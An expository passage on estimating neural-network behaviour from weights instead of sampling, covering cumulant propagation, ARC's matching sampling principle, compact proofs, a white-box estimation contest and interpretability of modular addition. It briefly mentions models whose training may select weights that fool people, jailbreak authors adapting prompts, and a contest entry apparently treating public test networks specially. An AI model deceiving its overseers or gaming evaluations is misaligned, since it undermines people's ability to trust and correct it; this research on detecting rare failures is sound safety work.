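The Gaussian estimate is about 17% too high because Y's distribution isn't Gaussian. Both inputs are negative a quarter of the time, which makes Y exactly zero, and a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. Correcting the estimate requires numbers that describe how the shape of Y's distribution differs from a Gaussian.

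### Cumulants

These numbers are called cumulants, and the mean and the variance are the first two. Their definition uses averages of products. To get the average of a product, one takes every way of dividing its factors into groups, multiplies the cumulants of the groups, and adds up the results. For two and three factors, writing κ for a cumulant, this gives

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

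With a single factor, κ(X) is the mean. The first equation then gives κ(X,Y) as the covariance, which measures how much X and Y tend to rise and fall together, and κ(X,X) as the variance. Presuming independence means setting κ(X,Y) to zero.

In the second equation, κ(X,Y,Z) is what remains after accounting for the means and covariances. Suppose X and Y are independent, fair coin flips that count as 1 or −1, and Z is their product. All three means and all three covariances are zero, so you can't tell from them that the three variables are related. But XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1.

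All third and higher cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero, so treating Y as Gaussian ignores Y's own higher cumulants. Restoring them one at a time should improve the estimate. Y's third cumulant is zero because its distribution is symmetric. Its fourth is E[Y⁴] − 3E[Y²]², or about 0.56. The correction for a fourth cumulant κ₄ is −κ₄/(24σ³√(2π)), where σ is Y's standard deviation. Here this is about −0.017, which lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313. Adding the sixth cumulant lowers it to 0.309.

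This is slow progress towards 0.282, since the fourth cumulant removes only about a third of the error. The example is unfavourable, however, because Y combines only two units. Sums of many independent quantities are close to Gaussian, so both the error and what remains after the correction shrink quickly in wider layers:

| Units in the sum (half added, half subtracted) | Error with mean and variance only | Error with the fourth cumulant as well |
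|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 0.0003% |

In a deeper network, one must also track how units depend on each other. Suppose the tiny network had a second output, ReLU(−Y). The two outputs can never both be positive, so their covariance is −0.282², or about −0.08. Someone who ignored this would calculate a variance of 0.52 for their sum instead of 0.36. If the sum then went through another ReLU, the calculated mean would also be wrong.

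Wu and colleagues call the general method cumulant propagation. They choose the highest order of cumulant to track, then update all cumulants up to that order at every step. Matrix multiplication changes the cumulants of each order by a simple exact formula. The nonlinear function is harder to handle, so they replace it with a polynomial that fits best where a unit's values are most likely to fall, and use the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants. Tracking higher orders gives more accurate estimates in wide networks, but the computation required grows quickly. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, about 33,000 different variances and covariances, and 2.8 million different third-order cumulants.

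Parts of the method are older. Wu and colleagues trace formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU unit with Gaussian input back to at least 1999, and others have since added covariances. Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of one network from its actual weights, whereas the many theoretical results about networks with random weights describe the average behaviour of a whole population of networks, as did the earlier average over random formulas.

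### The matching sampling principle

To turn its hope of matching sampling into a precise conjecture, ARC considers a network M with weights θ and two inputs: a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The matching sampling principle says that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

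- **Runtime:** G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- **Error:** averaged over random contexts, the squared error (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output over x.
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The error bound equals the error from sampling. If ε is 0.01, sampling means averaging 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error is 0.01 × √0.25, or half a percentage point. G must be at least as accurate in about the same time.

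The context prevents a trivial solution. Without it, π could be the number "0.42", and G could print that number without using the network's structure. With a 100-bit context, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the list of weights. The explanation also has to be fixed before anyone draws the context, so to do well on most contexts it must contain something more general than a list of answers.

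The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because some contexts can be as hard as any problem in computer science. For example, the context could be a program that the network runs. As ARC points out, an estimator accurate for every context would then have to analyse every possible program without any advice about it.

#### Randomness that no explanation removes

Sampling is hard to match, because a random sample is probably representative whatever the network does. To explain why deduction might match it, ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.50, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs are enough to detect the difference, so a deductive estimator that still gave 0.50 would be less accurate than sampling.

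This may happen because different parts of the circuit use the same inputs, like the two conditions that shared x₂. An explanation could include this overlap, and the estimator could then correct for it without running the network.

Alternatively, only the first ten bits may affect the output, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There may be no reason why the share is 49% instead of 50%. ARC calls such facts unexplainable randomness and does not expect the explanation π to contain them. π should include the fact that only ten bits matter. The estimator then runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and counts how many output 1.

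If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator should count the 1s from those runs and assume that half of the remaining combinations give 1. If the outputs are like coin flips, the typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. This improvement is modest, which is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general.

The example also shows a limit of structural explanation. A person could know everything there is to explain about this circuit and still have to run it on all 1,024 possible inputs to learn its average output. Because the runs would cover every input, they would give the exact average rather than an estimate from a sample.

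#### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling itself satisfies the conditions on runtime and error, so the principle would be trivial without the requirement that G be mechanistic. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The closest is one of its researchers' rule against ever assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole, so if two neurons fire together on 100 sampled inputs, you can't assume that they usually do.

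Banning randomness would not separate deductive estimation from sampling. Christiano and colleagues note that someone could replace random inputs with a fixed list from a complicated formula and get equally good estimates. This method would explain no more than ordinary sampling does. Conversely, the estimate for the prime-factor function was deductive even though somebody chose the 1,000 numbers at random.

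Hilton says that people at ARC can confidently classify most cases as mechanistic or not, but can't yet state a definition that others could check. Until they can, nobody can prove the principle for all networks, and a critic who proposes a counterexample may disagree with ARC about what counts as mechanistic. ARC can still test particular algorithms against sampling, and everybody would agree that cumulant propagation for a given network avoids sampling.

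Wu and colleagues point out that the principle would apply even to how often one chess-playing network beats another. If it holds, someone with the right explanation could estimate the win rate from the rules of chess and the two networks' strengths and weaknesses. The estimate would be as accurate as one made by having the networks play, and would take about as long.

The first version also requires only that an explanation exist. ARC's second version therefore requires an "explaining" algorithm to produce π while the network trains, using at most a fixed multiple of the computing that training takes. If the multiple were one, training and explaining the network would together take up to twice as much computing as training alone. Like the no-coincidence conjecture, both versions assume that a behaviour too unusual to be luck has a reason that somebody could write down.

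### Guarantees instead of best guesses

An estimate based on the presumption of independence may be badly wrong, and someone who can't accept that risk could ask for a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) developed a way to turn an explanation of a network into a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a researcher writes a program called a verifier, which takes the weights and the explanation and returns a bound that holds even in the worst case. The bound should be as close as possible to the true accuracy, and the proof should require as little computation as possible.

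These aims conflict, as with the 20-bit toy network that wrongly outputs "yes" when its first ten bits are all 1. Running all 1,048,576 inputs proves that its failure rate is exactly 0.098% when all inputs are equally likely. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is the longest. Someone who has shown from the weights that a "yes" requires all ten bits to be 1 can prove the same figure in a few lines. Someone who has shown only that it requires the first five to be 1 can also write a short proof, but it guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 1/32, or about 3%, which is 32 times the true rate.

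Understanding a network can therefore shorten a proof without loosening the bound. Christiano and colleagues consider checking every input a deductive argument but a bad explanation, because each step seems to work out by coincidence. They tentatively suggest judging an explanation by how unsurprising it makes a fact, minus a penalty for the explanation's length.

Gross and colleagues tested their method on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had a single layer and no MLP, and its task was to output the largest number in a list. The researchers wrote proofs using different amounts of knowledge about how the networks worked, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of a bound can serve as a test of the explanation behind it. If the explanation leaves out something important, the verifier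 must allow for more possible failures, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies compounding structureless errors as a key obstacle to proving how well a network performs from its weights. A trained network contains many small deviations from any neat explanation. Suppose there are 1,000, each between −0.001 and 0.001. If they are independent and equally likely to take any value in that range, their total will typically be about 0.018 in size. But a proof has to allow for the possibility that every deviation is 0.001 and the total is 1, about 55 times as large. In a network with several layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless.

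The presumption of independence would solve this problem but give up the guarantee, and Gross and colleagues suggest moving toward it. This seems sensible for large networks. Their method did not shorten every part of the proof even for their one-layer transformers, and they left networks with MLPs for future work.

### Where the input distribution comes from

Cumulant propagation, ARC's estimators and compact proofs all need an input distribution, and they all end with a statement about a population of runs, such as an average output or an accuracy. They can therefore replace sampling, but not statistical description. Cumulant propagation also uses statistical descriptions at every step in between, since a layer's means, variances and covariances, such as the variance of 0.341 in the tiny network, are properties of many runs and not of any single run.

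The result depends on the input distribution, as any failure rate does. If the inputs to the tiny network had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its average output would double to 0.564.

The mathematics is simplest when inputs are Gaussian or consist of fair coin flips, but real prompts are neither. ARC proposes using a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. For an image classifier, one could analyse the generator and the classifier together as one network whose inputs are those random numbers. A failure rate calculated this way would be useful only if the generator's images resembled those that people send.

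ARC accepts that deduction can't reveal what users send, such as how often they ask for homework help or relationship advice, and is willing to learn this from samples. It still insists on deduction for the model because, it argues, training has selected the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nature has not been optimised in this way.

Combining calculation with sampling can use data more efficiently than sampling alone. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average output of a single ReLU unit from 1,000 observed inputs. The inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and a mean of 0, but she doesn't know the mean. If she runs all the inputs through the unit and averages the outputs, her typical error is √(0.341/1,000), or about 0.018. If she instead uses the inputs to estimate their mean and then calculates the average output from the bell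 curve, it is √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. The second method is more accurate because it uses the known shape of the distribution. If the inputs don't follow a bell curve, this method may settle on the wrong answer however much data she collects, whereas the plain average will still approach the right one.

ARC's reason for trusting samples of inputs is also weaker when the inputs are jailbreaks, because the people who write them are trying to make the model fail and can change their prompts after the model's owner has finished collecting her data.

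## How weight-based estimates compare with sampling

The argument for redundancy is that an estimate deduced from the weights is at least as accurate as one from random runs that use the same amount of computing. Researchers have tested this on several kinds of network, and whether it holds depends heavily on the network's shape and on whether it has been trained.

### Wide networks with random weights

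Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on untrained MLPs, whose weights are random. Every layer had n units, where n is the network's width. The weights were drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs were also Gaussian. The task was to estimate the average value of each output of one particular network, given its weights.

Averaging N random runs gives a mean squared error of 1/N times the output's variance. For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, tracking all the means and covariances takes about as much arithmetic as n runs and gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n². Sampling would need about n² runs to match that. At width 256, ignoring constant factors, tracking the means and covariances takes as much arithmetic as 256 runs and is as accurate as 65,536 runs.

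Wu and colleagues prove that this advantage, a factor of n, also holds for smaller errors if their method tracks higher cumulants. For larger errors, they prove only that the method matches sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a polynomial nonlinear function, though they believe they could extend it to functions such as ReLU.

The proof guarantees nothing at any particular width, so they also ran experiments on ReLU networks of width 256. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion runs. To match their best algorithms, sampling would have needed around 1,000 times as much arithmetic with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight, their algorithms did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Choosing evenly spread inputs instead of random ones made sampling only one to ten times more efficient.

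The covariance between two different units shrinks as a network gets wider, and so do errors in approximating it, but a unit's own variance doesn't. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width, and sampling outperformed their method in wide networks.

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are currently often slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. The operation counts also leave out duplicate calculations that the current code performs but a better program could skip. ARC expects more engineering to fix this, which seems plausible.

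The results are strongest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They set a computing budget of about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. With that budget, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for any probability below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

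### A public contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. A white-box method uses a network's internals, while a black-box method only runs the network. Contestants could use either or both, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to use no black-box sampling.

Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every unit in the last layer. AIcrowd explains that no formula gives the true averages, so the grader estimates them from a very large number of runs. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget the program used, subject to a minimum share.

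Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget of about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Participants' own write-ups agree:

- skye_nygaard (2026) ran each network on a fixed set of inputs.
- Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, submitted one entry based on Wu and colleagues' method and another designed to score well.
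- *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a cumulant method with fitted corrections, whose creator also entered a sampling program. The sampling program scored almost six times better.
- Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a separate network to carry cumulants from layer to layer.

| Phase 1 entry | Method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
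|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's comparison | Random sampling | 6.47 | |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed inputs | 2.42 | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, for score | Fixed inputs and a correction from the weights | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | Cumulants | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | Cumulants with fitted corrections | about 59 | 17.7 |
| Pepper | Learned cumulant method | 150 | 19.5 |

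Several of these figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), one participant's survey of the others' write-ups, which he summarized with a language model's help.

In all these networks, doubling an input doubles every activation, because ReLU only cuts off negative numbers and the layers add no constants. One can therefore average over input lengths exactly and run the network only to average over directions. For their fixed inputs, several teams chose the same 66,048 directions, which cover the space very evenly. They consist of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites.

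These directions don't depend on the network's weights. Christiano and colleagues noted that replacing random inputs with a fixed list explains no more than sampling does, so the improvement still came from running the network, though on fixed inputs instead of random ones. According to jamesrahenry, a participant called kaileh57 proved that, in an idealised model of wide networks, no other fixed set of that size could do more than about 0.02% better unless it gave some runs a negative weight. A large improvement from the same number of runs will therefore probably require using the weights of the particular network.

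Someone may already have found a better method than the published ones. When the original *A technique census of Phase 1* appeared on 13 August, the leading entrants had published nothing. AIcrowd then rescored the entries, and the top two, whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain, disappeared from the leaderboard. The entry that took first place scored 0.18 × 10⁻⁷, about five times better than Team Puffi's, and its method is also undocumented.

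The public scores may also overstate how well the entries perform, because participants could study the 50 public networks in advance. AIcrowd also ran every entry on 50 private networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant noted that one entry used the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that it treated the public ones specially. AIcrowd had not announced the results on unseen networks when it opened Phase 2.

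### Why errors build up with depth

Cumulant propagation makes a small approximation error at every layer. Sampling runs the actual network, so its only error comes from the limited number of runs.

*A technique census of Phase 1* describes the work of a participant called hyojun_kwon, who found that an error in a layer's mean reaches the next layer at almost exactly its full size, and that each layer adds its own error. If every layer shifted the mean by 0.0001 in the same direction, the total error after 32 layers would be 0.0032, about four times the typical error of plain sampling in Phase 1, which was about 0.0008.

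Tracking more cumulants helps less in deep networks. In hyojun_kwon's tests of ARC's third-order program, the improvement shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and the fourth-order program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Another team found a likely reason, which is that units close to switching on or off increasingly do so together as depth increases. These units are then no longer nearly independent, so a sum of many of them can be far from Gaussian.

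Correcting one part of a weight-based calculation can increase its final error, because some of the errors cancel. jamesrahenry describes an experiment in which a participant replaced the approximate variances in a well-tuned calculation with the true ones, and the final error became 8.5 times larger.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. L/n was 4/256, or 1/64, in their four-layer experiments and 32/256, or 1/8, in Phase 1. With cumulants tracked up to third order, the conjectured limit on the error is therefore 512 times higher in Phase 1.

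The comparison also depends on the computing budget. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at several widths and depths, giving both the same amount of arithmetic. At the Phase 1 shape they were about equally accurate. The analytic method matched sampling up to a depth of about 24 layers at width 128, and up to at least 48 at width 1,024. But at width 256 the shared budget allowed only about 512 sampling runs. Phase 1 allowed 127 times as many, which cuts sampling's mean squared error by a factor of 127. The extra computing doesn't improve the simple analytic method, because its error comes from what it leaves out.

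### Using weights and samples together

The best documented entry in Phase 1 combined sampling with calculation from the weights. Suppose a unit in layer 9 averages 0.52 over a set of runs, while a calculation from the weights puts its true average at 0.50. The chosen inputs probably push this unit up a little too often, and that will also have affected the output. Someone who can estimate the effect on the output can subtract it, a technique statisticians call a control variate.

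Team Puffi did this for all the units in layer 9, estimated how the differences carried over to the last layer, and subtracted three quarters of the result. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the mean squared error by 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.8% to 26.3%, and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The team calculated the layer 9 averages using 90 coefficients it had fitted to other networks, so even the analytic half of the method was partly inductive.

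How well the correction works depends on how accurate the calculated average is. Later layers are more closely related to the output, so a correction there could remove more of the sampling error, but their averages are also the hardest to calculate. One participant found that a correction at layer 24 removed 45% of the mean squared error when he used an almost exact average. When he used the calculated average instead, corrections did progressively worse at later layers.

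Other teams divided the work differently. One team used the weights to predict which units would almost always be off or almost always on. A unit that is always off can be skipped, and one that is always on passes its input through, so the team could concentrate its runs on the rest. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* describes an entry that ran inputs through the first 31 layers and treated the last one analytically. It scored 4.98 × 10⁻⁷, worse than several entries that only sampled.

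Hybrids therefore show that weight access can make sampling more efficient. This is a weaker claim than the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that deduction alone can always do as well as sampling. Anyone using a hybrid still generalises from observed runs to unobserved ones, and so must still consider whether the observed runs are representative.

### Wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2 the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd said the aim was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive while keeping enough layers for depth to remain a challenge. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, is now 1/64, as in Wu and colleagues' four-layer experiments. The budget again covers about 65,000 runs.

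This seems to have reversed the result. The most detailed account is *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a one-person team that ranked tenth of 139 on 10 September. 504aldo's entry tracks third-order cumulants and part of the fourth order, and never runs the network on an input. Its mean squared error was 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ using a quarter of the budget, for a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. Adding samples to the weight-based estimate hardly helped. A hybrid would have had to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of at least 33 to be worthwhile, and the best reduction 504aldo found was a factor of 1.5.

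Most of the work went into reducing computation. Wu and colleagues' third-order algorithm would need 3.7 times the computational budget for a network of this shape. 504aldo found that the next layer depends on only two slices of the large table of third-order cumulants, and then looked for efficient ways to calculate those slices to within about 2%.

The entry is partly empirical because it estimates part of the fourth-order cumulants with 16 numbers fitted to eight public networks. 504aldo doesn't know why the pattern behind these numbers exists. But an earlier version without them scored 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 50 times better than sampling. The results are self-reported, and a language model wrote all the code. However, another participant submitted a version of the published program and got the same mean squared error from the official grader.

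Submissions close on 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet. AIcrowd will decide it by running each team's chosen entry on networks that no one has seen. The teams leading on 10 September had entries that were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute, but they had not explained their methods. 504aldo guesses that they represent the distributions in some other way, but they could also be using methods that involve running the network.

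The organisers chose this network shape to suit cumulant methods, so success here doesn't show that deduction generally outperforms sampling. The two phases together suggest that ARC's expectation is right for random networks that are wide enough for their depth, and that nobody has published a method that meets it for narrower ones.

### Trained networks with 10 to 432 parameters

The networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection are trained but tiny. The smallest one that ARC works through is a recurrent network with two hidden units and ten parameters. It receives two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and has to identify the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts, a rate ARC's researchers derived from the weights.

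A hand-built version is easier to follow and never makes a mistake. After it reads both numbers, its first unit holds x₁ − x₀ and its second holds x₀ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by zero. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the units hold 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second number, 1.

The trained network does almost the same thing, with slightly uneven weights. The researchers derived its error rate in four steps:

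1. The network's choice depends on whether a quantity Δ is positive or negative. Because the network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, one can divide the plane of possible inputs (x₀, x₁) into six wedges around the origin. In each wedge, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive numbers a₀ and a₁.
2. The network should pick x₁ when x₀ is larger, and x₀ when x₁ is larger. In four of the wedges, the sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee this.
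3. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong when x₀ and x₁ are so close that this difference decides the sign of Δ.
4. In each of these two wedges, the inputs that cause errors form a sliver with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Together the slivers cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π. For two independent Gaussian inputs every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 12,900.

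The weight-based estimate takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match it. It also explains the errors structurally, showing which inputs cause them and what would remove them. Anyone could use it to work out the error rate for a different distribution of inputs.

ARC tests whether such an explanation is complete using a method it calls surprise accounting, which adds up how unlikely the result of each check would be if the weights were arbitrary. Checking the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four contributes 14 bits, since each check had two possible results. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four wedges adds 4 bits, and finding them equal to within one part in 2¹¹ in two wedges adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks 40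 bits is plausible for this network, but nobody has measured the selection exactly.

Checking every region becomes impractical as networks grow, because the number of regions increases exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region, which made their estimate roughly as efficient as sampling.

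The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers. Its researchers worked out what five of its 16 units do. One approximately stores the largest number before the most recent one, and another stores how much the most recent number exceeds that. Most of the other 11 units have too many strong connections to be analyzed separately. The researchers also had no good way to handle the small errors in their approximate descriptions, which matter more in the more complex units. They never turned what they knew into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

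A laptop can sample ten thousand runs of this network in a moment, which gives an estimated accuracy of 95.3% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched this as a major breakthrough.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The closest test on trained language models is older. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared ways of estimating how often small transformers would produce a particular unlikely token across eight kinds of input, including English text, Spanish text and computer code.

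Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. They use the model to search for inputs that make the rare token more likely, run those inputs more often than they would naturally occur, and give each one less weight in the average to compensate. Two others, called activation extrapolation methods, run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a simple distribution to the resulting activations or output scores, and extend that distribution to values absent from the sample. All four rely on samples of runs, so none is a mechanistic estimate in ARC's strict sense.

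The importance sampling methods had the lowest average loss, a measure of error. For one of the models, their losses were 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 for the better of the two activation methods and 6.5 for a constant guess. For another, the figures were 3.2, 3.2, 4.9 and 6.9, in the same order. One of the importance sampling methods had the lowest loss for every kind of input on both models.

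A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, in which case it estimates their probability as zero. It also needs the exact probability of every input, which developers rarely have for real prompts. The better activation method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. It treats directions in the activations as independent once they are uncorrelated, but extreme values in a language model's activations remain related.

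The proposed alternative splits a rare event into steps. If an output occurs once in a billion runs, one can define nine increasingly extreme levels so that one in ten runs reaches the first, and one in ten of the runs that reach each level also reaches the next. Each step is common enough to estimate from samples, and multiplying the nine estimates gives the probability of the whole event. This method improves sampling but still depends on it.

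### From random networks to trained ones

ARC studies random networks because every trained network started as one. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which estimating the average output of a random network is the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the estimate, or accompanying advice, after each small change to the weights during training. ARC describes the results on wide random networks as only part of the base case, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

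The main obstacle is that cumulant propagation relies on the weights being random. In a wide network with random weights, sums of many units are nearly Gaussian and no particular combination of units matters much more than the others, so it is enough to keep the lowest-order cumulants. Training selects weights that make particular combinations matter. Suppose a trained network has a unit that indicates whether an odd number of ten other units are on, and each of those ten is on half the time, independently of the rest. Knowing any nine of the ten reveals nothing about that unit, so the relationship appears only in an eleventh-order cumulant. A layer of 256 units has about 10¹⁹ eleventh-order cumulants. No algorithm could track them all, so it needs a way to identify which ones to track.

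One of ARC's ideas is to find a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, and then extend to that process its work on independent Gaussian weights. ARC admits that this can't be quite right as it stands, because a network might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. A description of the weights would then miss whatever structure the result had.

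Direct evidence on training is mixed. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples, possibly because the weights became less random during training. They also cite a 2022 study by Fischer and colleagues that tracked only means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. So the approach doesn't fail as soon as training begins, but neither experiment estimated rare failures in a network that somebody else had already trained, which is what ARC ultimately wants.

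Success on random networks is probably necessary for ARC's plan, since a method that failed on them would probably fail on anything more complicated, but it is weak evidence that the plan will work. The algorithms succeed because random weights lack the kind of structure that training creates, and AlgZoo shows that researchers can fail to understand this structure even in a network with 432 parameters. The best reason for optimism is that each training step changes the weights only slightly, so each update to the advice might be small too. But training takes many steps, and small errors could build up over them as they do over layers.

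Language models would bring further difficulties. Wu and colleagues tested only MLPs, while a transformer also has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens by multiplying activations together. Another open problem they list is handling input distributions known only through examples, such as the distribution of users' prompts.

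## What interpretability methods now predict about language models

Most interpretability researchers look for the algorithm that a network has learned, in a form people can read, and expect its behaviour to follow from that. ARC, by contrast, aims to calculate a failure rate. The argument that statistical descriptions are redundant requires interpretability researchers to succeed on language models, but so far they have come closest to full success on a network that does one kind of sum.

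### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those but got most of the others wrong for thousands of passes through the data. Then it rather suddenly learned to answer almost all of them correctly.

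By studying the weights and activations, the researchers worked out how it does this:

1. The network places each number on a circle with 113 evenly spaced points. On the simplest such circle, 50 sits at 159.3° and 80 at 254.9°.
2. It adds the two angles. The total is 414.2°, which is 54.2° after a full turn, and 17 sits at 54.2°.
3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by the angle of c and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. The cosine is exactly 1 if c is right and smaller otherwise.
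4. It does the same on several circles at once, adds up the cosines for each c and picks the highest total.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and adds angles using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The network needs several circles because one doesn't separate neighbouring answers well. On the simplest circle, the right answer, 17, has a cosine of 1, and the wrong answer 18 has a cosine of 0.998. The main network studied used five other circles, on which each number lies 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 points beyond the previous one. If the cosines from these five circles are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

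This explanation predicts what will happen if someone alters the network, as well as its outputs, which anyone could list by running all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect of alterations with the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five circles, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they instead removed everything except the five circles from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

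The explanation also made it possible to detect a change during training that the test results didn't show. The five circles began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, but the network's results on unseen pairs improved suddenly only after about 9,400. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when that improvement would come.

### What the explanation had missed

The network became the field's standard example of success, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still builds on it because its circuits are so well understood. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 2023 account described the inputs and outputs of the network's MLP layer without explaining how the layer turns one into the other. The only way to check that part was to run every input.

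Yip and colleagues filled the gap for a related family of networks. They found that each unit in the layer contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of the rectangles approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − kc).

Here φ runs over a full circle, k stands for one of the circles, c is a possible answer, and s is half the sum of the two input angles. The right-hand side is the cosine from step 3, up to a constant. With this formula, the researchers could prove a limit on the layer's error from its weights, as in a compact proof, without running every input.

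The networks that Yip and colleagues studied average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles as described above. The average lies in the direction of half the summed angle (or directly opposite), and the MLP layer doubles that angle. Zhong and colleagues, who discovered this method in 2023, called it the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm of the original network. Unlike the clock, it fails on a circle where the two numbers sit on opposite sides, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. Yip and colleagues found that their networks use extra circles to compensate.

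The training settings can therefore determine which method a network learns, and Zhong and colleagues found both methods in one network. Someone who had read only the 2023 account would have predicted a pizza network's answers correctly but misjudged which input pairs give it a weak signal.

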